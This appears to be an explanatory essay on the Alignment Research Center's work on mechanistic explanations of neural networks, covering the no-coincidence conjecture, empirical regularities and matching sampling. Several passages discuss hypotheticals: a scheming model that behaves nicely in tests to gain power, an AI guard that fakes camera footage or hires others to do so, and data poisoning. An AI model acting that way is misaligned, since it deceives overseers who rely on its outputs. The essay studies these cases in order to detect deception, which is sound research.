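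ARC then tried circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, where the coincidence was that the output is never all zeros. This stopped the verifier from succeeding by sampling, since it would typically need about 2^n samples to find an all-zeros output. But deep random circuits still tended to ignore their inputs. The current version uses reversible circuits, which cannot ignore their inputs because different inputs always give different outputs. ARC knows of no similar flaw in this version, but says it would revise the conjecture if someone found a verifier that met the conditions by clever sampling.

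### Why 99% and not 100%

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) points out that a stronger conjecture, requiring a verifier that never accepts a circuit without property P, would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Most complexity theorists, including ARC's researchers, believe that NP = coNP is false.

The argument starts from Circuit-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a Boolean circuit D with n input bits and one output bit ever outputs 1. It is as hard as any problem in NP, because a program can translate any other NP problem into it in polynomial time. From D we build a circuit D′ that takes three n-bit blocks, x, y and z. D′ never changes x or y. It leaves z unchanged if D(x) = 1, and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. Running D′ twice restores the original input, so D′ is reversible.

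Now let z be all zeros. If D(x) = 1 for some x, then D′ leaves z unchanged on that input, the output ends in n zeros, and D′ lacks property P. If D(x) = 0 for every x, then D′ always changes z to all ones and has property P. So D′ has the property exactly when D never outputs 1. (ARC's footnote mistakenly states that D′ has the property when D is satisfiable, but the construction is sound.) An infallible verifier would therefore give us short, checkable certificates that a circuit never outputs 1. Every coNP problem would then be in NP, so the two classes would be equal. Conversely, if they were equal, an infallible verifier would exist.

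The 99% version is much weaker because it lets the verifier make mistakes on unusual circuits. For example, a circuit might leave its first n bits alone and shuffle the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only 2^n cases now matter, each with a chance of 2^-n, so the circuit has property P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. The verifier must accept every such circuit that has P. It may be unable to distinguish these from the ones that lack P, but it can safely accept both, because hardly any random circuit leaves its first n bits alone.

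The verifier therefore only has to detect structure that could give a circuit property P. It could start by counting the gates of each type and accepting any circuit with unusual proportions. ARC's researchers compare this with testing strings of bits for randomness. Nearly all long random strings contain between 49.9% and 50.1% zeros, so counting zeros can identify many atypical strings. No such test works for every string, which is why they see a large difference between 99% and 100%.

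### Raising the 99%

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) argues that the difference may be smaller than it looks. It starts from a slightly weaker conjecture, in which the 99% refers only to random circuits that lack property P. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, says the two versions are equivalent if only a tiny fraction of random circuits have the property, which ARC thinks is very likely.

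A circuit is a false positive if it lacks property P but some advice makes V accept it. Deciding whether a circuit is a false positive is an NP problem, since an input that violates the property, together with the advice, certifies a "yes". Deciding whether a circuit lacks P is as hard as any NP problem, by the construction with D′. So there is a polynomial-time program f that turns every false positive into a circuit that lacks P, and every other circuit into one that has P.

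The new verifier requires acceptable advice for both C and f(C). If C has property P, it is not a false positive, so f(C) also has P and acceptable advice exists for both. If C is a false positive, f(C) lacks P, and the new verifier accepts C only if V also wrongly accepts f(C). If f(C) resembled a typical random circuit, this would happen at most 1% of the time, and the error rate would fall from 1% to 0.01%.

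But f might turn every false positive into a highly structured circuit that V also wrongly accepts. The argument therefore needs an extra assumption, called Reduction-Regularity. Roughly, in every round there is a translation for which V rejects at least some fixed fraction of these circuits. If the fraction is 10%, each round removes at least a tenth of the remaining errors, and 44 rounds bring the error rate from 1% to below 0.01%. More rounds can bring it as close to zero as we like.

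This does not make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, because each round can make the verifier much slower. If ε is the permitted error rate, the running time might grow exponentially in 1/ε. Hilton finds even the amplified conjecture plausible, and would not lose much confidence in the original if someone proved that it implies the amplified form. But he sees no clear reason why the extra assumption should be true.

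If the verifier's running time depended on 1/ε only through its logarithm, ARC would have a serious problem. We could set ε below one divided by the number of circuits, and the verifier would make no mistakes while still running in polynomial time. The conjecture would then imply NP = coNP. ARC's researchers doubt that there is any easy proof of this kind.

### From circuits to neural networks

Random reversible circuits are very different from neural networks, so applying the conjecture to neural networks takes some care. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) worked out which random networks are suitable. Suitability depends on the activation function, the simple nonlinear step between layers.

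Suppose we give two different inputs to a network with random weights and compare the results at each layer. With the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the results become more and more alike. A deep random ReLU network has almost the same output for every input, so it would be unsurprising if some output never occurred. With tanh, an S-shaped function that is symmetric around zero, the results become less and less related. Dunbar and Aaronson show that correlations vanish with depth exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. ReLU averages 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so subtracting this constant from it makes the correlations vanish too. Their analysis uses an approximation for wide networks and generally requires the width to grow exponentially with the depth.

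In a talk published as *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson describes the resulting version of the conjecture. The network takes 2n bits and returns n numbers, and the rare property is that no input makes all n numbers negative. Each number is negative half the time, so the arithmetic is the same as before: each of the 2^(2n) inputs has a 2^-n chance of making all n numbers negative. He suggests treating an all-negative output as catastrophic. The question is whether a network that never produces one always has some short, checkable feature that sets it apart from a random network.

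A reader of ARC's post sketched a version closer to real language models. In this version, a program generates random text with some regularity in it, and the rare property is that a transformer predicts this text with a low average loss. The conjecture would be that suitable advice exists for every transformer with this property, but for at most 1% of random transformers.

This version may be too easy, because the verifier might again be able to rely on sampling, as it could in ARC's first version for circuits. The reader notes that testing the transformer on a few fixed passages would not be enough, since a transformer with a low average loss might happen to do badly on those. But the advice could select one of many random-looking sets of passages. A transformer with a low average loss must do well on at least one set, while a random transformer would probably do badly on every set. The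 sketch also leaves out that a language model's loss depends partly on facts about the world that it learned from its training text.

### Reasons for doubt

ARC's researchers acknowledge that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. Aaronson is sceptical too, and suspects that when a network has the rare property, it will by default have it for some "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* also leans towards "false". David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who doubts that anyone can formalise heuristic arguments, also doubts the general principle. In *refuting NCP*, a set of informal notes on trying to refute the principle, awestover guesses that it holds for many compressible systems, for "dumb reasons", but not in general.

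One objection comes from mathematical logic. In any standard system of axioms, some fairly short provable statements have only astronomically long proofs. Some patterns in arithmetic also hold for a very long time before they break. The critic argues that it would be strange if these two things never occurred together, and that when they do, a striking pattern has no short explanation. ARC's researchers reply that an explanation can be a heuristic argument rather than a proof. The critic answers that any fixed system of heuristics will have gaps of its own, just as every system of axioms does.

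The reply based on counting seems stronger to me than the one about heuristics, because it limits what ARC has to explain to surprising facts, and most facts without a short reason are not especially surprising. If a program stops after exactly 100 steps, there may be no further explanation, but there was also no strong reason to expect anything else. A counterexample would have to be a circuit that has property P against odds of e^(2^n) to 1 and yet has no structure that a short string could describe. Nobody seems to have produced a convincing candidate.

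There is little direct evidence that every surprising behaviour has an explanation. ARC's researchers generated small reversible circuits with property P and found that each had very obvious structure that gave it the property. This is encouraging, but small circuits have little room for complicated reasons, and the researchers' belief about large circuits rests mostly on the same intuition as Gowers's principle.

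ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, it cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out circuits that have property P purely by chance. The conjecture is true if NP = coNP, so a refutation would also prove that NP and coNP differ, which would resolve a major open problem in computer science. In late 2025 Aaronson said that he and Dunbar had not determined whether the conjecture is true, and no proof or refutation appears to have followed.

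### What alignment would still need

The Alignment Research Center says that if the conjecture turned out false, it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change its research direction. Dunbar and Aaronson write that a refutation would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, and that we should then expect them inside AI models. This goes too far, because the first condition covers every circuit with property P. One strange family of circuits would be enough to refute the conjecture, even if gradient descent never produced anything like them.

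A true conjecture would not give developers a safety test either. The 99% condition limits the verifier's mistakes only on random circuits, and trained networks are very different from random circuits. A verifier for networks could accept every trained network as "possibly structured" and still meet both conditions. In the example where the first n bits stay the same, about 63% of the circuits that the verifier accepts lack property P. Developers who want to know whether a network ever gives a forbidden output need a much more reliable verifier.

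Developers would also need to find the advice, and the conjecture is only that it exists. Suppose someone obfuscates the circuit that flips every bit, using a program that takes some random bits. The result still has property P, and the original circuit and the random bits together give a short explanation of why. A verifier can check this explanation by running the program again and comparing the results. But anyone who has only the obfuscated circuit may have no practical way to recover the explanation. Obfuscation of this kind is therefore no counterexample to the conjecture, though it would defeat a developer looking for the advice. Gowers suggests that, on average, the greater a coincidence is, the easier it is to find the reason for it. His evidence comes from natural statements that mathematicians have studied, which nobody designed to hide their reasons.

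## Facts learned from data that the network cannot explain

The no-coincidence principle is about mathematical facts, but much of what a language model does depends on facts about the world. Given the word "Barack", GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, will probably continue with "Obama", because a man of that name won the 2008 US presidential election and people wrote about him a great deal. That history isn't in the network's weights, so anyone explaining the network has to accept, as a fact about the training text, that "Obama" usually follows "Barack". ARC's researchers use the term "empirical regularity" for a fact like this, which the network learns from data but whose cause lies outside the network.

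David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who doubts the no-coincidence principle, finds empirical regularities even more daunting than formalising heuristic arguments. In 2025 he wrote that ARC kept putting off its hardest questions until it could deal with these regularities, and that it was avoiding the subject because it had no way to make progress.

### Where to stop explaining

Matolcsi's objection has four steps:

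1. ARC hopes to find an explanation for every behaviour it observes in a network.
2. Some behaviours, such as writing "Obama" after "Barack", have no explanation inside the network, so ARC has to accept them as facts about the data.
3. If ARC also accepted "the model behaves nicely when the prompt asks it to" as a fact about the data, its explanations would be useless for alignment. A deceptive model behaves nicely in tests too, and the explanation is supposed to show why.
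4. ARC therefore has to separate the regularities it may accept from the ones it must explain, and nobody knows how.

The second step is hard to dispute. An ARC researcher conceded in the discussion of Matolcsi's argument that every realistic use in alignment faces the issue, because any model capable enough to worry about will have learned from real data.

In 2025 ARC wanted a scoring rule for explanations that would reflect how important each part of a model's behaviour was to explain, rather than a sharp line between what needed explaining and what did not. A search would then improve the explanation until it had used a set percentage of the compute used to train the model. The scoring rule would have to treat "Obama" after "Barack" much like an axiom, so that the search would leave it unexplained. But if a model behaved nicely only as a strategy, the search would have to break that behaviour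 down into claims such as "the model wants power" and "seeming nice in tests helps it to get power". Matolcsi knew of no good plan for a scoring rule that would do both, and he doubted that one was possible.

### Apples and the Moon

Capacity allocation is the problem of directing the search's limited budget to the facts that matter. Matolcsi illustrates it with a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth. The model uses both facts but has no theory that connects them. By most standards, an explanation that derived both from gravity would be better than one that listed them. A scoring rule that rewarded such connections could therefore lead the search to Newton's theory, which the model never learned. Finding that theory could take far more compute than training the model did, and the budget might run out before the search reached anything related to deception.

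Limiting the search to explaining the model's thinking, and not its picture of the world, would require separating the two, which Matolcsi doubts anyone can do. Some facts about the world also need explaining. For example, if a model would misbehave on seeing a certain signal, developers need to know what probability the model assigns to that signal. The model may also be unable to explain much of its own workings, just as people can't explain much of their own psychology. Matolcsi concludes that the search should probably aim to explain only what the model itself understands. But he worries that this treats the model too much like a person, because he sees no meaning in asking what a tiny network that finds the second-largest number in a list "understands".

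A defender of ARC's plan replied that training already solves a similar problem. A network doesn't have enough parameters to memorise separately that apples fall, that pears fall and so on, but it does have to memorise that "Obama" follows "Barack". Gradient descent determines which facts to compress and which to store just by lowering the loss. A good scoring rule for explanations might work the same way, treating a fact as basic only if training had done so. Matolcsi answered that this is unsurprising for a method that favours simple, accurate models, but that such a method may still produce a scheming model. A search for explanations is harder because it must always explain the scheming, even when this makes nothing simpler and has no bearing on the model's performance, while ignoring countless other details that don't affect performance.

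### Explaining all of the computation

Christiano replied to Matolcsi in 2026, after returning to ARC, and agreed that its old position had been worrying. ARC had expected to treat some logical facts as empirical regularities, such as the rule of thumb that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. If such a regularity needed no explanation, it was unclear why "the model tells the truth" should need one.

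ARC now wants to explain everything in a purely computational system, whose rules and inputs are fully specified. Suppose a chess network becomes 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent when it loses its queen. The estimator should predict this figure more accurately than it could by playing out games. Christiano expects the first step to be estimating who wins when both sides move at random. This would involve tracking how features of the position and their interactions change during the game. ARC would only then try to explain why a network's evaluation of a position predicts the winner.

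The new position is still only a goal, but it removes much of the ambiguity in Matolcsi's fourth step. No fact about a chess program's play counts as basic if it follows from the program and the rules. The position also makes failure easier to recognise, because when ARC can't explain a behaviour, it can no longer dismiss that behaviour as an empirical regularity.

Christiano also thinks the Alignment Research Center (ARC) no longer needs capacity allocation to find explanations of the computation. In 2025, searching for explanations required deciding which questions about a model were worth explaining. ARC now wants advice that describes all the structure the model has learned, and it leaves the rest to an estimator with an adjustable computing budget. In ARC's Boolean circuit example, the advice lists the ten input bits that matter and the estimator checks their combinations itself. In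 the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says a model's behaviour contains an exponential amount of such unstructured detail, which the estimator should capture more finely as its budget grows.

This change handles the example of the apples and the Moon well. If the model stores the two facts separately, the advice only has to describe two pieces of the network. Gravity would be a shorter account of the world, but it isn't part of the network. The change also answers Matolcsi's point about scheming, since nobody has to rank scheming as important if the advice covers everything the model has learned.

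With these changes, ARC has to explain far more. Its advice must capture every piece of learned structure, including all the puzzles about the model's inner workings that Matolcsi hoped to leave out. Christiano admits that the changes make the programme look much more ambitious. He says they shift the difficulty to its earlier steps and make the later ones more plausible.

Researchers could also try to replace real inputs with a generator, a network trained to turn random numbers into realistic inputs, and have another network judge whether each of the model's outputs is catastrophic. How often the model causes a catastrophe would then be an entirely mathematical question. Matolcsi objects that the generator must have learned from real data, so ARC would still face the same problem when explaining the generator. He also points out that the approach doesn't work for an AI system that searches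 the web or talks to people, because its behaviour depends on things outside these networks.

### Simple facts about the data

For real data, Christiano proposes that a program should first learn facts about the inputs. ARC would take these facts as given and explain mechanistically why the network behaves as it does on such inputs. The facts should be as simple as possible. He argues that this preference can take the place of Matolcsi's missing line.

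The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, and a tiny set of the model's parameters represents it. Christiano says "This model always behaves nicely when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself, though it looks just as simple in English, because stating it precisely requires a description of the model. He accepts that the data could in principle come from a process that draws an input at random, checks whether the model would behave nicely on it, and draws again if it wouldn't. But he says no sensible learning system would adopt such a complicated hypothesis. ARC instead wants to derive the model's performance from a huge collection of simple facts, which together correspond very roughly to a subset of the model's parameters.

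Some network behaviour cannot be explained by simpler facts. If a network has memorised a million random yes-or-no answers, no description shorter than the full million-bit list will reproduce them. Christiano accepts that this behaviour has no further explanation, but he argues that a dangerous model would contain machinery for planning, memory and inference, and that its behaviour would follow from that machinery together with a smaller set of facts about the data.

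This is a good answer to the "Obama" example because it replaces a vague distinction with a comparison of complexity. But it depends on the language used to express the program's facts. If that language can refer to the model without describing it, "draw again unless the model behaves nicely" becomes a short hypothesis. ARC would have to prevent such references, which may be harder when the model has helped produce or select its own training data.

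Christiano grants that capacity allocation, or determining which facts about the data the program should learn, remains a problem. He wants it to learn roughly the same facts as the model. A model learns by lowering its loss, so he thinks a program that learned everything needed to predict that loss would capture at least everything the model could have learned. The program might still discover gravity, since a preference for simple facts makes this more likely. But if it used the same kind of training and a similar budget, it would not have to keep searching until it succeeded. The greater danger is that it might miss something the model learned, and ARC has yet to show that this can be avoided.

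### Why ARC trusts nature more than models

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) refuses to assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones, which seems to conflict with learning facts from examples. In his account of ARC's work, Mike Winer defends an exception for facts about the source of the data. Developers have to measure how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework rather than relationships, because nobody can deduce it. Gradient descent has heavily optimised the model's parameters to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, but nothing has optimised nature in this way. Winer therefore thinks developers can safely learn about the data's source by sampling, provided they study the model mechanistically.

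Winer's simplest case is an input that follows a bell curve with a known spread but an unknown mean. Suppose the standard deviation is 1, the mean is actually 0, and the network fails whenever the input is above 3. The true failure rate is about 0.135%. With 10,000 example inputs, developers could estimate this rate by counting failures. They would expect 13 or 14, and their estimate would typically be off by about 27% of the true rate. If they instead used the examples to estimate the mean and then calculated how much of the curve lies above 3, the typical error would be about 3%. Winer notes that the squared error of both methods is inversely proportional to the number of examples, but that the second method has a smaller error for the same number of examples.

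The calculation assumes that inputs follow a bell curve. If inputs above 3 were ten times as common as the curve implies, the second method would be badly wrong, while developers who counted failures would see about 135 of them. For much rarer failures, the sample would contain no examples to count and nothing to correct a wrong assumption about the curve. Winer acknowledges that the method probably needs some prior assumption about the distribution. He suggests more flexible ones, such as the outputs of a generator with random parameters, but these can also be wrong about rare inputs.

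Winer makes an exception for data poisoning, in which someone plants examples in the training data to make a model misbehave. This exception may be larger than it sounds, because text from the web includes advertising, propaganda and the output of other AI systems, much of it optimised to influence readers. Some authors of this text may be trying to fool developers. This doesn't refute Winer's argument, but it means that "facts about the data" are safe to learn by sampling only where no such author has a reason to interfere.

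### Tools and people outside the network

The next problem Matolcsi raises is that an AI system's success can depend on things outside it. An explanation of its high success rate must include why the Python interpreter works if the system runs Python code, what is on the web if it searches the web, and how people behave if it talks to them. Nobody could derive all this from the system's weights. ARC decided that the explanation should contain as much about these things as the system had learned. Matolcsi then found it unclear whether ARC was explaining why the system succeeds or only why it expects to succeed.

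Christiano answers that ARC wants to explain the actual success. The explanation would include facts about the environment, such as "a calculator returns the right answer when someone types in an expression". A program would learn these facts much as a neural network does, by making predictions and reducing their error. But it would predict intermediate quantities instead of the raw data.

This clarifies what ARC is explaining, but it also means the explanation is only as reliable as the facts the program has learned. Under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that ARC can't describe the real world formally without machine learning, and that it matters how well the learned hypotheses generalise to new situations. ARC hopes to avoid relying on how an agent generalises, but it would still rely on how the learned hypotheses about the world generalise. That is a real improvement if those hypotheses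 have no goals of their own, but it offers less protection when the system encounters tools or people unlike any in the data.

### Explanations that rest on goals

People often explain events by someone's goals. Matolcsi expects a shop to have food on its shelves because the staff are fairly competent and stocking shelves is their job, even though he doesn't know where the food comes from. He thinks that in a world full of people and AI systems, any short explanation will have to include steps like this.

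Such steps can hide what the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to find. In ARC's version of the camera case, the cameras watch a diamond in a vault. Suppose an AI system guards the vault, and the explanation of the footage is "the guard wants the cameras to show a diamond, and the guard is competent". This explanation is true whether the guard protects the diamond or fakes the footage. The same problem arises if the guard hires people or builds another AI system to do the work. Matolcsi never learned how much of this kind of explanation ARC would allow.

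ARC's current standard rules out the shortcut for the guard itself, because the guard's competence is a fact about its computation and the advice has to describe the mechanism that produces it. But the people the guard hires are outside the network, and a program could learn from data the simple fact that people usually do what they are paid to do. An explanation that includes the guard's instruction may still reveal the tampering if the guard pays someone to replace the camera feed, but it may not if the guard pays them to "make sure the footage looks right".

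Christiano agrees with Matolcsi that when an AI system builds another, both the developers and the AI that built it will be uncertain whether the new system is aligned. He says ARC's methods don't guarantee that an aligned AI system will succeed in aligning its successors. ARC would give that system the best techniques available, just as it tries to help human researchers. This narrows what ARC promises, which is reasonable, but it doesn't answer Matolcsi's question about hired people.

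### What ARC has postponed

Writing for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Winer says it has spent "very little time thinking concretely" about real data, though he thinks a problem that ARC didn't know how to approach has recently become a series of limited technical questions. Christiano treats this work as a second phase, after ARC can explain purely computational systems. In *Returning to ARC*, he lists the separation of facts about the environment from facts about the computation among the ambitious goals that he gives a 10% chance of success.

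He defends this order by arguing that ARC could quickly test its ideas about real data once it could explain computational systems. He also expects that if ARC fails, it will probably fail on those systems too. The ARC researcher who conceded the importance of empirical regularities made a similar case, arguing that the problem should become more concrete once ARC has a working notion of explanation. But Matolcsi persuaded him that ARC should work on both problems in parallel to some extent.

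It makes sense for ARC to start with computational systems, because if it fails there, it need not attempt the rest. Success would be less conclusive. Christiano estimates that explaining why a chess program's evaluation network predicts the winners of random games would get ARC perhaps halfway to explaining a language model. Matolcsi said in 2025 that he would be extremely impressed by a single method that could explain several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, and would then have hope for realistic ones. When Christiano replied, Matolcsi said he no longer followed the work closely enough to respond.

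## Whether explanations can be found as cheaply as models are trained

Even if every behaviour of a network has an explanation, a program still has to find it. Training a large language model takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips. If explaining the model took a thousand times as much computation, no developer would pay for it, so the plan depends on how much computation explaining a model takes compared with training it.

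### The 2022 argument

In his December 2022 essay for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano argued that the two costs might be about the same. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose researchers have formally defined an explanation and written a verifier, a program that scores how well a candidate explains a behaviour. Finding an explanation is then a search for a string with a high score.
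2. Training is also a search, for weights with a low loss.
3. Writing down an explanation takes no more parameters than the model has.
4. The cost of a search depends on the size of what it is looking for.
5. So a search that can find the model can also find the explanation, and developers can run the two searches side by side.

Christiano gives the example of GPT-3's tendency to use the words "happy" and "smile" together. He hoped that an argument for this correlation would need no more parameters than GPT-3 itself, which has 175 billion.

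The conclusion follows most easily for an exhaustive search, which tries every possible string. If a model takes 30 bits to specify, the search for it tries up to 2^30 candidates, or about a billion. A search for an explanation of at most 30 bits tries no more than that. The two searches therefore take similar amounts of computation, provided that scoring an explanation takes no more computation than measuring a model's loss.

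Local search is a more realistic model of how large networks are trained than exhaustive search. It starts with some weights, tries small random changes and keeps any that lower the loss. The third premise must then hold at every step: given a good explanation of the current network, the update to the explanation must be no larger than the update to the network. If a useful change to the weights takes 20 bits to specify, the search finds it in about a million tries. If the matching change to the explanation takes 40 bits, finding it takes about a trillion. The explanation could need a larger update if a small change to the weights brought into use a large part of the network that previously had no effect. The explanation would have to describe that whole part at once, unless it had already done so while the part was idle.

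Gradient descent calculates which way to adjust each weight instead of trying random changes. Christiano thought it was more complicated to analyse than local search, but that an argument that worked for local search would very plausibly extend to it. Gradient descent needs a score that can improve gradually. The error of a heuristic estimate can shrink a little at a time, but a formal proof with one wrong step is invalid, so it gives gradient descent no gradual improvement to follow.

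In a comment on *Returning to ARC*, a reader objected that the plan sounds like a bet on P = NP, the claim that whenever solutions to a problem are quick to check, they are also quick to find. Christiano replied that the plan might well fail but "isn't really related to P=NP". His 2022 argument supports this reply because it concerns only models that a feasible search has already found, while P = NP is a claim about every instance of every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

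### Gliders in the Game of Life

Christiano did not think the third premise was quite right. His counterexample comes from the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970. The game takes place on a grid of square cells, each alive or dead, and all the cells update together at every step. According to the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *2D CA Glider Database*, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives only if two or three of its neighbours are alive.

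A glider is a pattern of five live cells. After four steps the same shape reappears one cell further along a diagonal, so a glider travels across the grid until it hits something.

Suppose scientists can see only two cells, A and B, which are 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each is alive 0.1% of the time. If the two were unrelated, we would expect A to be alive and B to be alive 100 steps later only 0.0001% of the time. The scientists see this 0.01% of the time, a hundred times as often, because a glider takes exactly 100 steps to get from A to B.

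The scientists then train a model to predict what they see. Suppose the model fills a large grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, runs the rules for 1,000 steps and reads off A and B. A heuristic argument that treats all cells as independent predicts no connection between A and B. A better one estimates how often a glider forms in the right place and meets nothing on the way. Even a crude version of this estimate predicts that the pattern appears about 0.004% of the time, 40 times the first estimate and within a factor of three of the true rate.

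The glider is small, but other correlations might depend on much larger patterns. Christiano says that the rules of the game fit into perhaps 200 bits, while the explanation of some correlation might involve a particular pattern of 250 cells. An exhaustive search for the rules would try up to 2^200 candidates, and a search for the pattern up to 2^250, about 10^15 times as many. This gap can grow without limit, because patterns can be any size while the rules stay the same.

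He solved this by counting the computation needed to run the model as well as the computation needed to find it. Gliders can produce a large correlation only because the grid is big enough for them to appear often by chance. With 10% of cells alive, the probability that a given 5 × 5 block contains one particular glider surrounded by dead cells is 0.1^5 × 0.9^20, or about 1 in 820,000. A grid of 10,000 × 10,000 cells should therefore contain about 120 of them at the start. A program that generated random blocks and tested each one would find a glider after about 820,000 blocks on average, which is much less work than simulating the whole grid for 1,000 steps.

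The same reasoning applies to the larger pattern. If half of all cells start alive, a particular 250-cell pattern appears about once in 2^250 places. A model in which it appears by chance has to simulate about that many cells, so a search using the same amount of compute can try that many patterns. The revised premise is that finding an explanation takes no more compute than finding the model and running it. In 2022 Christiano considered this plausible and knew of no clear counterexample.

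The repair depends on the mechanism occurring often in the model's own computation. A search limited to a few runs would almost never encounter a mechanism that operates on one input in a trillion. If training built that mechanism, the search would have to follow the training to find it, but if it arose by accident, there may be nothing to find until it operates.

### The matching sampling principle

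Christiano's 2022 argument did not specify how accurate an explanation's predictions had to be. The Alignment Research Center set a standard in *Competing with sampling*, which states the matching sampling principle in symbols.

Let M be a network architecture and θ its parameters. The network's output is M_θ(c, x), where x is a random input and c is the extra input that serves as a question. The estimator, G_M, receives θ, the advice π, the question c and a tolerance ε. ARC conjectures that every architecture has an estimator, and every choice of θ has some advice, that meet these conditions for every ε above 0:

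- The length of π is at most O(|θ|), where |θ| is the size of the parameters.
- The estimator runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²).
- Its average squared error satisfies E_c[(G_M(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].
- The estimator is mechanistic.

Here O(...) means "at most a constant multiple of", E_x and E_c are averages over random x and c, and Var_x is the variance of the output as x varies. If ε is 0.01, the estimator can take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network, and its squared error may be at most one ten-thousandth of the variance, which is exactly what sampling achieves with 10,000 runs.

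ARC limits the length of the advice π partly because it wants to learn π alongside θ, so an update to π should take about as long as an update to θ. Its researchers also believe that a description about as long as an object can capture all of the object's structure, and that any exception would be an outrageous coincidence.

The question c must be long enough that π can't simply contain all the answers. If c has 100 bits, there are 2^100 (about 10^30) averages to estimate, far too many for π to list. If c had only 10 bits, there would be 1,024 averages, and the advice for a large network could easily include them all.

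The error bound applies to the average over random questions because nobody could expect accuracy on every question. A question might be a computer program that the network runs on x. Since π is the same for all questions, it can't explain that particular program. To be accurate on every question, the estimator would have to understand even the most awkward program without help.

The conjecture is still very broad, because it covers every architecture, including one that treats θ as an arbitrary computer program and stops it after a million steps. An estimator for this architecture would be enough for all the others, since such a program can simulate any network. ARC also considers giving the estimator random programs as questions, with no advice. Its estimates would then have to converge on the right answer for every program as its budget grew. ARC calls this claim "arguably bold" and suggests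 that the estimator would probably have to search for structure systematically on its own.

ARC wants to find failures too rare for sampling to detect. Its researchers expect an estimator that matches sampling in every case to do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and the network's structure shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^-18. Sampling would need about 10^18 runs to see one, but about three million runs are enough to roughly estimate the three separate probabilities. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano states a stronger conjecture, that on every problem mechanistic estimates improve faster with extra computation than the best empirical method does.

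### A circuit that depends on ten bits

A short calculation shows why the advice π for ARC's 100-bit Boolean circuit should mention the ten bits that matter but not the 49% average. If the circuit's outputs on all 2^100 inputs were like separate coin flips, their average would typically differ from 50% by about 4 × 10^-14 percentage points, so a difference of one point would need an explanation. Once π includes the fact that only ten bits matter, there are only 1,024 coin flips, and their average typically differs from 50% by 1.6 points, so a difference of one point is ordinary.

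If the estimator checks as many combinations as its compute allows and splits the rest evenly, the typical errors for random circuits of this kind are as follows.

| Runs of the circuit | Error of sampling (percentage points) | Error with the advice (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6.3 | 1.5 |
| 512 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,024 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0 |

In relative terms, the advice helps least at 512 runs, where it only halves the error. This is why ARC's general conjecture is about matching sampling rather than beating it. A network may contain a lot of detail that has no deeper reason, and an estimator with time to check only part of it can't do much better than sampling.

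According to ARC, if an estimator still does worse than sampling after receiving the advice π, then π must have left out some of the structure. This makes the conjecture hard to refute by experiment, because even if one π fails, a better one might exist.

### Explaining a network while it trains

The matching sampling principle includes no way to find the advice. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore has a second version, which it calls "train and explain". Let T be a training algorithm that turns a random seed s into parameters θ. The seed contains all the random bits that training uses, including those that set the initial weights and select the examples at each step. ARC conjectures that for every T there is an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into advice, with Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)). The estimator must then match sampling on average over random seeds as well as random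 questions.

Since E receives the same seed, it can follow the whole training run. ARC imagines E building the advice π in parallel, so that when gradient descent adds structure to the weights, E adds a description of it to π. This is close to the stepwise argument of 2022. The original version of the principle is the special case in which neither algorithm has a time limit, so T can output the worst possible parameters and E can output the most helpful advice.

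If E takes as long as T, the total cost doubles, so a $100 million training run would cost $200 million with its explanation. ARC calls this doubling "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". But O(...) allows any constant factor, so the conjecture could still be true if E took ten times as long as T, which would bring the total to $1.1 billion.

The 100% also covers only the search for π. Each estimate takes about as much time as 1/ε² runs of the network, and developers who trained a model to lower the estimated risk would need many estimates. To explain a finished model, they would first have to repeat its training, which would raise the extra computation to 200%. They would also need the original data and seed, so they could not explain most models that someone else trained.

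### Advice that nobody checks

The estimator in these conjectures does not have to verify that π is true, whereas the 2022 argument began with a verifier. ARC gives two reasons for thinking that the train-and-explain version does not need one.

One reason is that, under the conjecture, the estimates are already accurate on average over training runs. If E reliably produces good advice, developers don't also need a proof that each piece of advice is correct.

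The other is that some true advice has no short proof. Suppose T generates a huge number of random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. That network's average is high by chance, so nothing in its structure explains it. E tracks the selection, so it can record in π that the average is unusually high for a random network, but it can't include a short proof for the estimator to check.

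ARC considered requiring advice that the estimator can verify, but the estimator would then need about |θ| times as long. If the parameters take 1,000 bits, there are 2^1,000 possible networks, and the most extreme of them is, by chance, about 37 standard deviations from the average. Its squared deviation is therefore more than 1,000 times the usual one, and reducing the error to the level of sampling takes a similar multiple of the computation. For a network with billions of parameters, checking the advice would make each estimate take billions of times as much computation, which ARC does not expect to be feasible.

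These are good reasons not to demand a proof, but gradient descent can only improve π if there is a score to improve. Developers could score π by how well the resulting estimates match samples, but advice could score well and still be wrong about failures too rare to appear in any sample. An average over training runs also gives limited reassurance to a company that trains its largest model once, so ARC would have to show both that the average error is small and that bad advice is rare.

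### What the advice might look like

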